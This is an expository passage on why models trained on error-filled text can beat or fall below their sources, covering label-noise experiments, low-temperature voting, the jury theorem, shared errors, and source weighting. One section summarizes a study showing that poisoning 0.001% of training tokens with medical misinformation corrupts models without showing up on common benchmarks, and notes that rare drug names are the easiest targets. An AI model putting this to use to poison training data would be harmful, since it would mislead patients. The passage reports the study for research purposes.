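The limit in Proposition 1 applies to a program that samples from the probabilities it has learned. A program that always gives the most likely answer can do better than all of its sources, as long as their mistakes don't concentrate on the same wrong answer. Image classifiers are a clear example. Developers train them on labeled pictures, usually with the same cross-entropy loss used for language models, and the classifiers then report the most probable class by default.

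### Learning digits from wrong labels

In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues wanted to train a classifier for eye disease on conflicting diagnoses from many doctors. They first tested whether a network can outperform whoever labels its examples. They deliberately corrupted the training labels in MNIST, a standard set of correctly labeled handwritten digits. Each label had a 50% chance of changing to a random wrong digit in one experiment and an 80% chance in another.

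A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of the digits in the test images. When half of the training labels were wrong, its error rate rose only to 2.29%. When 80% were wrong, the error rate was 8.23%, so the network read about 92% of the digits correctly even though only 20% of its training labels were correct.

In the 80% experiment, one in five handwritten 3s is labeled 3. The wrong labels are split evenly among the other nine digits, so each appears on only about 8.9% of the images. That makes 3 more than twice as common as any other label. A network that matched these proportions perfectly and sampled from them would be right 20% of the time, as often as the labels. The classifier instead reports the most likely digit, which is 3 every time.

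Guan and colleagues corrupted the labels once, before training, so the network saw only one label for each image. The errors could therefore cancel only across images that look alike. A network that treats similar-looking 3s the same way can't fit all their conflicting labels, and its loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the proportions of those labels.

Errors may not cancel when a large network memorizes the label of each image. According to Kaplun, Malach and colleagues, networks that fit noisy labels perfectly reproduce the noise on new images. They behave as if they were sampling from the noisy labels, even though they output only their top answer. Kaplun and colleagues also show that such a network is a bad classifier but can be a good teacher for a second network that imitates its answers. Whether errors cancel therefore depends on both the training examples and how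 closely the network fits them.

### How many labels can be wrong

Suppose a question has *K* possible answers, a share *ε* of the labels are wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong answers. The right answer then has a share of 1 − *ε*, and each wrong answer has a share of *ε*/(*K* − 1). The right answer is the most common one if

1 − *ε* > *ε*/(*K* − 1)

Multiplying both sides by *K* − 1 and rearranging gives

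*ε* < (*K* − 1)/*K*

The limit is 90% for the ten digits. At 90%, every label is equally common whatever the image shows, so the labels contain no information about the image. The limit is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 99.7% for a birthday.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that suitable neural networks can tolerate any amount of this kind of noise below the limit. Their proof includes images that are ambiguous even with perfect labels, such as a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. If an image belongs to a certain class with probability *p*, the noisy labels give that class the probability

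*q* = *ε*/(*K* − 1) + [1 − *ε* − *ε*/(*K* − 1)] *p*

Below the limit, the number in square brackets is positive, so a class with a higher *p* also has a higher *q*, though the noise shrinks the differences between classes. A network that picks the most likely noisy label therefore makes the same choice as one that had learned the true probabilities, even if nobody knows how noisy the labels are.

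The theorem describes what happens as data grows indefinitely, and it assumes that the network's probabilities converge on the real proportions. Earlier proofs had established this convergence for certain kinds of networks. Priebe and colleagues also trained ordinary image networks without enforcing the assumption, and the networks' accuracy fell very slowly until the noise was near the limit.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derived the same limit independently in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. By their account, accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, should drop off only when more than 99.9% of the labels are wrong. Learning from labels close to that limit would take an enormous amount of data, because the right label would be only slightly more common than any wrong one.

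### More noise requires more data

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on correctly labeled digits, adding up to 100 randomly labeled examples for each one. With 100 added, about 11 of every 101 labels are right (the original and about ten that are right by chance), and each wrong digit gets about ten. The right label therefore leads each wrong one by only about one percentage point. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, classified 91% of the test digits correctly, and the simplest network they tried got 40% right.

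The tests on harder pictures used less noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network got about 85% right when trained with ten random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each clean one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

To read 90% of digits correctly, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each was accompanied by ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by fifty. Including the random labels, the totals were about 22,000 and 510,000 examples.

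A rough calculation shows why the numbers rise so quickly. Suppose the network pools *N* labels from similar images, and the right label's share exceeds each wrong label's by *d*. The right label will then lead by about *Nd* votes. When each digit has roughly a tenth of the labels, chance typically shifts this lead by about √(0.2*N*) votes. The right label reliably wins only if *Nd* is much larger than √(0.2*N*), so *N* must be much larger than 0.2/*d*². If *d* is halved, the network needs four times as many labels.

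With *r* random labels for each clean one, *d* is 1/(1 + *r*), so the total number of labels needed is proportional to (1 + *r*)², and the number of clean labels needed is proportional to 1 + *r*. Going from ten random labels per clean one to fifty should multiply the clean labels needed by 51/11, or about 4.6, which is close to the factor of five that Rolnick and colleagues found.

Guan and colleagues used information theory to calculate how much information a noisy label carries. A correct label identifies which of ten digits an image shows, which is about 2.3 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit). A label that is right 20% of the time carries only 0.044 nats, so 60,000 such labels should be equivalent to about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. By the same formula, a label that is right half the time carries more than a fifth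 as much information as a correct one.

Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the errors cancel within each batch of training examples. At each step, the training program calculates an adjustment to the network's parameters for each example in the batch, then averages these adjustments. The adjustments from random labels go in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels are similar and add up. Larger batches did make the network more robust to noise, as this explanation predicts. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, the network's accuracy didn't fall at all as they increased the noise.

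None of this makes noise harmless. For the same number of examples, clean labels always worked better.

### When errors favor one answer

Real mistakes rarely spread evenly over all the wrong answers. Rolnick and colleagues tested the effect of uneven mistakes by making some wrong digits more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. In one version, the most common wrong digit was the one that networks most often confused with the right one. Accuracy stayed about the same as with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, and then it collapsed.

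Oyen and colleagues give the limit as *s*/(*s* + 1) when the wrong labels for a class are spread evenly over *s* wrong answers. It is 90% with nine wrong answers, 67% with two and 50% with one. The limit depends on how many wrong answers people actually give, not how many are possible. If everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same answer, the limit is 50%, as it is for a yes-or-no question, even if the question has a thousand possible answers.

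Mistakes can also be more common in one class than in another. Priebe and colleagues quote an earlier result that if 10% of the labels in one of two classes and 30% in the other are wrong, both well below 50%, a classifier trained without knowing those rates can still end up with twice the lowest possible error rate.

Errors can fail to cancel even when the average error rate is below the limit, because the limit applies to each question separately. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, but the mistakes are all on the same fifth of the images and everyone makes the same ones. The classifier will learn the wrong answer for every one of those images, because they have no correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

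Oyen and colleagues tried something similar with artificial data, points on a plane in ten overlapping classes. They concentrated the mislabeling on the clearest examples of each class and gave them the label of the most likely wrong class. Accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. They chose this pattern to do damage, and real errors are more likely in ambiguous cases, but the result shows that the 8.23% in the digit experiment depended on the mistakes being random, as Guan and colleagues stressed.

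### Low temperature as a majority vote

For a language model, lowering the temperature has the same effect as reporting only the top class. *Transcendence* contains three further results about this.

Proposition 2 states that a model that always gives the most likely answer under the mixture distribution scores higher than the best source if and only if a model that samples at every sufficiently low positive temperature does too. The two models' scores converge as the temperature approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the sources, but the winning answer needs only more probability than any other answer, which may be far less than half.

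By Proposition 3, a model trained on a single source can outperform it. Suppose the source knows every answer, but with probability *ρ* it picks one of the *K* possible answers at random. It gives the right answer with probability 1 − *ρ* + *ρ*/*K* and each wrong answer with probability *ρ*/*K*. The right answer is more likely than any wrong one unless *ρ* is 1, so a model at a low enough temperature will be more accurate than the source. This is the digit experiment in another form, since the source's error rate, *ρ*(*K* − 1)/*K*, is always below the limit.

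A model that learns only from one person's writing could therefore be more accurate than that person, if the person's mistakes are slips they wouldn't repeat. Experts seem to make some mistakes of this kind. When the eye doctors in Guan and colleagues' data graded the same image again later, they gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time.

Proposition 4 is about specialists who know their own fields and guess about everything else. Suppose five specialists each know one field, the questions are divided equally among the fields, and every question has four possible answers. Each specialist is right on all the questions in their own field and a quarter of the rest, which comes to 40% of all the questions.

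On any question, the one specialist who knows the answer contributes 20% of the total probability to it. The other four spread their 80% evenly over the four possible answers, adding 20% to each. The right answer gets 40% in total and each wrong answer gets 20%. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 40% of the time, no more often than any of the specialists. Its accuracy rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5 and 84% at 0.25, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

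One person who knows the answer can therefore outvote four who don't, because the four spread their guesses over different answers. Eve's answer to question 10 would win this way if Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev made a new guess each time. But all four give the same wrong answer, so at a low temperature the model will always choose it.

### Chess models that beat their sources

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. Their only input was the list of moves, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The players in the training games were rated up to 1000 for one model, up to 1300 for another and up to 1500 for the third.

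The researchers measured the models' strength by having each play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. They had already estimated Stockfish's rating at each level by having it play on Lichess against programs that imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500. The model trained on the weaker players was rated about 450 points higher than the best player it had learned from. Neither model beat its sources at a temperature of 1, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't beat its sources even at the lowest temperature.

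The researchers then looked at where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at the low temperature and, for every position, sampled 100 moves that it might have made at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated the model's chance of winning after each move:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Played Stockfish's best move | Played one of its top three |
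|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The gain averaged only about two percentage points, but it was concentrated in a few positions, some of which improved by more than five. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes plays one of the losing moves. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with a single blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

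The table also shows that even at the low temperature, the model picked Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, far short of perfect play.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed to improve because stronger players' moves are less diverse. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but this doesn't hold for players rated 1500 and 2000. To test this, they took a million games from each training set and measured how evenly players spread their moves over the legal ones in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves were most varied among players rated up to 1000 and least varied among those rated up to 1500.

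This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames. It also counts players' choices between several good moves as variety, whereas the theory requires variety in their mistakes. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so perhaps a network of this size without the board as input can't play much better than that, whatever it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

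The researchers found no evidence that their models produce solutions a human expert couldn't find, or new abstract reasoning. They describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". In the theory, the model's top answer is always the one the sources already give most often, but the model gives it more consistently than any individual source can.

Zhang and colleagues also gave several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. The models scored higher at lower temperatures, so low temperatures help with language as well as chess. The results don't show that the models did better than the people who wrote their training text, because those people didn't take the test.

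### A hundred simulated experts

The single source in Proposition 3 makes a new mistake each time, but people often hold the same false belief for years. Mistakes like these can still cancel if different people hold different false beliefs. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues simulated five sources who sorted points into ten classes, each consistently using its own slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on all five did better than the best of them when their rules differed enough and the temperature was low.

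Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea with written facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with fictional ones. A language model couldn't have seen these facts before, so anything it got right must have come from the experiment's training text.

They then created simulated experts, each with their own version of the facts. In the hardest reported setting, an expert had a 20% chance of getting each fact right. Otherwise, the expert's version replaced one of the entities in the fact with another of the same type, such as the right country with a different one. The experts wrote paragraphs about the entities in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", always sticking to their own version. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from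 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs and tested whether it could complete sentences with the true facts.

With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature 0, four times the accuracy of a typical expert. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The experts' reliability and the model's learned probabilities were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model chose its answers.

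The number of experts mattered because each one always repeated the same mistakes. A model trained on a single expert would learn that expert's false beliefs. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones. If there were 50 wrong countries, one or two experts would name each of them on average.

For a fact with only five possible answers, experts who are wrong 80% of the time are at the (*K* − 1)/*K* limit, so adding more experts would not help. This may explain some of GPT-2's remaining mistakes, though it may also have failed to learn some of the facts.

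### Voting in ordinary text

The simulated experts all used the same sentence pattern, and chess players all use the same notation, but people on a forum word the same claim in different ways. Those differences affect the vote because a language model generates its answer one token at a time, so the vote is between wordings rather than claims.

For example, 36% of the adults in the 2017 survey believed that we use only 10% of our brains. Suppose that on a forum these people begin their answers with "Yes", while the other 64% are divided equally between "No", "Actually" and "That's", so that each truthful opening has a probability of about 21%. At a temperature near 0, the model will start with "Yes" and repeat the myth, even though most of the writers knew better. One remedy is to sample many answers at a higher temperature, group those that make the same claim, and take the largest group.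 Abreu and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of voting over a model's outputs improved its performance.

Voting also requires more than one source for the same fact, or at least for similar facts. With 365 possible dates, random errors about a person's birthday are spread thinly, so the correct date can win even when most sources are wrong, but only if many sources give that person's birthday. If the training text mentions it only once, no other mentions can outvote an error.

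Independence is the requirement that people most often fail to meet. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares models trained on random errors with models trained on errors that follow a consistent false rule.

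## Errors that most sources share

Always choosing the most likely answer removes mistakes that differ from source to source. But when most sources make the same mistake, this method makes a model less accurate than a typical source.

### How the vote reverses

Suppose each source gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question 30% of the time and repeats a myth the other 70%. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly is right 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, as often as any of the sources. At 0.5 it is right 16% of the time, at 0.25 only 3%, and near 0 never. Lowering the temperature had the opposite effect for the five specialists who guessed outside their fields, because their wrong answers were spread out. Sampling a hundred answers and taking the most common one doesn't help with the myth either, since about 70 of them will repeat it.

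The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general rule for juries in 1785. Suppose that an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if *p* is above one half, *P* rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, *P* falls towards 0. The second half follows from the first by symmetry: a person who is right 30% of the time is wrong 70% of the time, so a large group of such people will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

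| People voting | Majority is right if each person is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each person is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

At a temperature near 0, a language model works like a majority vote among an unlimited number of sources. If 70% of the text on a question repeats a myth, adding more text in the same proportions only makes the model more likely to repeat it.

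The relevant *p* is the share of sources that are right on the question at hand, which can be far below their average accuracy. The majority would still be wrong on question 10 no matter how many more people like Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev voted.

Copying can also make a false answer more common than the true one. Suppose ten writers separately research a yes-or-no question and seven get it right. If six websites then copy one of the wrong articles, the training text contains nine false statements and seven true ones. The six copies add no evidence, but a model trained on next-token prediction learns from them as it does from any other text.

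### Mathematics with random errors and with one false rule

Training could in principle make a model more likely to give true answers than their share of the text would suggest. True answers to different problems follow from the same few rules, which might be easier to learn than a collection of unrelated mistakes. Konstantin Krestnikov tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a 2026 preprint that he has since revised heavily.

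He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, so they had no other source of mathematical knowledge. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule. For example, the correct expansion of 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* is 2*x* + 15. A random error might turn the last step into 2*x* + 11, while a false rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets gives 2*x* + 5.

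Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this comparison is biased when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. It wins every comparison, even though it has only matched the proportions in the text. He therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced:

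share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false*ᵢ*)]

Half of the solutions to each problem are correct, so a model that only matches the proportions in the text scores 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. A higher score would mean that training favors correct solutions more than their frequency in the text accounts for.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
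|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favored the truth over random errors by nine percentage points. For a second set of problems, each appearing with either a correct or a wrong solution, the figure was almost the same, at 59.4%. No model favored the truth over the consistent false rule.

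The small models have low shares because weak models spread some probability over wrong solutions that weren't in their training text, and the measure counts all of it against them. The low shares don't mean that these models prefer falsehoods. In a related experiment with no false solutions in the text, the correct share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The shares just below 50% in the last column come mostly from the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. For problems whose true and false solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

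A 50% share can still win the vote at a low temperature if the other 50% is split among many errors. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most likely next piece of text, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and the one trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. Krestnikov's share measures whether training itself favors the truth, not whether the vote does.

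### Making the false rule more common

The more common answer usually got the higher probability when the errors were consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of test problems. When 80% did, the figure was 90%. Each problem had only one false solution here, so the comparison was fair. A model that had learned the proportions perfectly would have preferred the false solution every time.

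Random errors were much less harmful at the same ratio. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model assigned 36.1% of the probability to the correct solution, which made up 20% of the text. The two results come from different measures and model sizes, so the size of the gap is imprecise, but its direction agrees with what Rolnick and colleagues found when they gave digits unevenly distributed wrong labels.

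Krestnikov then studied what makes a set of errors hard to filter out, using larger models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. Each false solution added a wrong amount to a product, and the texts differed in how the program that wrote them chose that amount. When it chose at random, the models assigned about 55 to 57% of the probability to the correct solution. When the amount depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the amount followed a fixed rule that used all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned, the correct share was 53 to 56%.

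So the errors did the most damage when the model could predict which one would appear. Common myths seem to be like this, since someone who hears the question about dyslexia can usually guess which wrong answer people will give. But the experiment doesn't quite show that the models preferred the false system. The correct solution still got about 65% of the probability in a 474-million-parameter model when compared with only the one false solution that the rule produced. Its lower share when compared with all the errors may mean only that the models were less sure of the arithmetic.

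### An exception and three withdrawn claims

One consistent error didn't fit the pattern. When a false rule added the same fixed amount to the first product in a problem and left the remaining steps correct, the correct solution held 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Each problem had only one false solution, so the correct solution's larger share can't come from probability being split among several false ones. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. A consistent error can therefore be at a disadvantage in training, but nobody yet knows which errors are.

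He has withdrawn three claims from his first version. One was that models reject a false system more strongly the more information it takes to describe. Going from one false rule to two had raised the model's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%. But the share measure was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the increase came entirely from splitting the errors between two rules. The other two claims were that models actively prefer consistent errors and that models of every size prefer truth to random errors. He now treats compression, the idea in the paper's title, as a motivation for the experiments rather than an explanation of the results.

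This preprint has one author, its models are tiny by current standards, and nearly all of its evidence comes from artificial mathematics. The clearest test on ordinary text used Wikipedia paragraphs with names consistently replaced, such as "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

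False beliefs in real text also appear alongside a lot of related true text. A web page that gives the wrong dose for a drug may be in the same training data as trial results and hospital records that contradict it. When Krestnikov added steps to the problems that checked the answers against other kinds of mathematics, the smallest model's preference for the truth rose from 47% to 71% of pairs. He didn't compute the share for this version, and he draws no strong conclusion from the trend across model sizes. A self-consistent false rule that conflicts with the text around it may therefore be easier to reject than his main results suggest.

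### Medical advice that has changed

Because official medical advice changes, researchers can test for errors shared among experts by comparing a model's answer with both the old advice and the new.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models on medical questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them. In 2011, for instance, its reviewers wanted better trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk. Answering from memory, the models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions.

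This is weaker evidence that models repeat old expert mistakes than it looks, because the only possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". A model that picked one at random would give the outdated verdict a third of the time. The most common outdated verdict was also "not enough information", which may have fairly described the evidence when the reviewers wrote it.

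Vladika and colleagues looked up the titles of the reviews in the training text of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose training text anyone can search. Older reviews appeared more often, presumably because other writers have had longer to mention them. The researchers also read many of the models' explanations and found frequent references to old reviews. New evidence can therefore be in the minority in training text for years after experts have accepted it.

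A test with more answer options gives clearer results. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 questions about treatment guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1%, and the two other wrong answers 2.9% combined. About five in six of its wrong choices were advice that experts had once given. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figure was about three in five. Better models made fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes were outdated expert advice.

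The answer options may exaggerate the effect, because a language model wrote the other two wrong answers, which may have been easier to rule out than advice from a real guideline. The results are also evidence against the idea that models give outdated advice just because their training data contains more old text than new. GPT-5 chose the current advice more than four times as often as the outdated advice. When the question asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were at most about half as accurate as they were on current advice. Those questions should have been easy if old advice dominated what the models had learned.

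### Claims from retracted papers

Journals sometimes retract papers for fraud or serious errors. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. The papers had all received a lot of attention online. GPT-4o-mini answered yes, or gave a broadly positive reply, about two-thirds of the time, including for at least one claim that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

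A retracted claim may still be true, and other studies may support it. The researchers left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Journals may also have retracted some of the papers after October 2023, when the model's training text ended. And a retracted claim may not be one that most sources share, because it may come from a single paper that the press reported widely, with few articles later reporting the retraction.

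In a follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether three models make the same mistakes. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training text ended, and asked whether each had been retracted. The best model recognized 29 of the retractions and the worst 19.

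All three models were wrong about 125 of the papers, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent. A majority vote among the three would have recognized only 23 retractions, fewer than the best model and about as many as the average one.

The shared errors here may come from models answering "no" when asked whether an unfamiliar paper was retracted, rather than from shared misinformation. Hardly any published papers are retracted, so that answer is usually right. The models often gave as their reason that nothing in the abstract mentioned a retraction.

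### Planting false claims in training text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers chose what the training text contained, which they can't do with guidelines and retractions. They replaced some of The Pile, a large collection of text that developers use for training, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in every 100,000, was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models could still do well on common tests, as the review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out, so a developer who relied on those tests might not notice the problem.

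Such a small amount of text can still sway a majority vote, because only the text about a drug counts towards a claim about that drug. If one token in 100,000 comes from passages about the drug, replacing the same number of other tokens with false text about it would make half of the text about it false. The paper's supplement shows that names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common. A few false articles should therefore have much more influence on a question about an obscure medicine than on one about high blood pressure.

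The experiment establishes cause and effect, since the researchers changed the text and the answers got worse. It doesn't test the reversed vote directly. That would require training several models with different shares of false text on the same claim, and checking whether the most likely answer switches when the myth becomes more common than the truth. Krestnikov ran a similar test for mathematics, but only with small models and invented rules.

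### How much human error is shared

None of these studies measures how much of people's error on real questions is shared, and the average accuracy of the sources doesn't reveal it. Suppose that the sources are right 70% of the time on average, and that all the questions have two possible answers. A model that always gives the most likely answer could do very well or quite badly:

| How the sources' mistakes are distributed | Sources' average accuracy | Model's accuracy near temperature 0 |
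|---|---|---|
| 30% of sources are wrong on every question | 70% | 100% |
| All sources are wrong on 30% of questions and right on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| 60% of sources are wrong on half of the questions, and none on the rest | 70% | 50% |

In the last case, the model is less accurate than the average source unless it can recognize the 40% who know the answer.

The available surveys can't show which case is closest to reality. The same respondents in the 2017 survey were mostly wrong about dyslexia but mostly right about the 10% myth. Its questions were about known myths, as were many of TruthfulQA's, so both are poor guides to how often most people are wrong on ordinary questions. A true-or-false survey also can't show whether people who are wrong would give the same wrong answer in their own words.

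To find out how often the most common answer to a question is false, researchers would need to collect a fair sample of the factual questions people ask, have many people answer each one freely and independently, and establish the truth from evidence rather than from agreement. Even this would describe people rather than the text they write, and a language model learns only from the text.

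## Giving more weight to reliable sources

Unlike survey respondents, who each answer every question once, people on the web choose what to write about, and some write far more than others. The true answer can therefore be the most common one in the text even when most people believe a myth, if the people who know better write enough about it.

On the forum, 24 people out of 100 give the true answer about dyslexia and 76 give the false one. If each of the 24 posts four answers and each of the others posts one, the forum will contain 96 true answers and 76 false ones. The true answer then has a share of 56%, and a model at a temperature near 0 will always give it. True and false answers would be equally common if each well-informed person posted 76/24, or about 3.2, answers for every one from each of the others.

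### Who writes about what

Proposition 1, which says that exact imitation can't beat the best source, assumes that all the sources answer every question equally often. Abreu and colleagues dropped that assumption. Suppose there are two sources, *a* and *b*. On question *x*, they are right with probability *r_a*(*x*) and *r_b*(*x*), and they wrote shares *g_a*(*x*) and *g_b*(*x*) of the answers in the training text, which add up to 1. According to their Theorem 2.1, a model that reproduces the text's proportions can score higher than both sources only if

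E[(*r_a*(*x*) − *r_b*(*x*)) (*g_a*(*x*) − *g_b*(*x*))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. The first bracket is positive when *a* is the better source on a question, and the second is positive when *a* wrote more of the answers to it. The product is therefore positive when the better source wrote more.

The proof starts with the model's probability of being right on question *x*, which is *g_a r_a* + *g_b r_b*. Subtracting *r_a* leaves *g_b*(*r_b* − *r_a*), whose average must be positive for the model to beat *a*. Similarly, the average of *g_a*(*r_a* − *r_b*) must be positive for the model to beat *b*. Adding the two expressions gives the formula.

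For example, suppose half the questions are about medicines and half about reading. A pharmacist and a reading teacher each get 90% right in their own field and 50% in the other, so both are right 70% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the product of the gap in accuracy and the gap in share of the text is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both fields, and the model is right 82% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. If each writes half the text in both fields, the product is zero and the model is right 70% of the time, like its sources.

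Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. If the pharmacist also got 90% of the reading questions right, the average product would still be positive, at 0.12. The model would then be right 86% of the time, less often than the pharmacist.

Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with the same kind of fictional facts they had used for their hundred simulated experts. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy in each cluster. Overall, an expert knew 1% of the facts in one version of the experiment and 10% in the other. An expert with accuracy *s* in a cluster wrote down each fact there with probability *αs* + (1 − *α*). Experts who had every fact in a cluster wrong therefore wrote down none of them when *α* was 1, and a fifth of them on average when *α* was 0.8. The researchers trained a model on a million paragraphs for each setting. With enough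 experts, the model got nearly every fact right in both versions, and its accuracy rose with *α*.

Some of this success probably came from independent errors cancelling out. Suppose each expert knows 1% of the clusters perfectly and has everything else wrong. With *α* at 0.8, the one expert in a hundred who knows a fact always writes it, and each of the other 99 writes a false version a fifth of the time. Only about 5% of the sentences about that fact are then true. The true version can still be the most common one if the false versions all differ. The experts' false beliefs appear to have been random substitutions, as in the earlier experiment.

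Abreu and colleagues introduce selection as a remedy for a harder case, in which non-experts share the same misconceptions. If the other 99 experts all had the same false belief, *α* would have to be above 0.99 for the truth to win. Real writers who are wrong about a topic may also write about it more than experts do. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory may post about it every day, while most historians never mention it.

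### Weighting each person's opinion

A developer who knows who gave each answer can give some people's answers more weight. Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question independently, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true beforehand, and that each person is right with a known probability *p*. Bayes' rule then says to give each answer the weight

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

and to choose the side with the larger total. Someone who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and a source that is right 99% of the time gets 4.6. The better source outweighs five of the others but not six. If the six had all copied the same article, however, they should count only once.

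Researchers usually have to estimate reliability without knowing the true answers. Guan and colleagues, who did the experiment with mislabeled digits, faced this problem with 31 doctors who had graded photographs for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Different doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong on 23.83% of the test images, judged against the consensus three retina specialists had reached by discussing each disagreement.

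The researchers then built a network with a separate output to predict the grade each doctor would give. After training it, they froze these predictions and trained one weight per doctor for averaging them. This weighted network had the lowest error rate of all the versions they compared. They had expected some doctors might be better at certain kinds of image, but letting the weights vary from image to image didn't improve the results.

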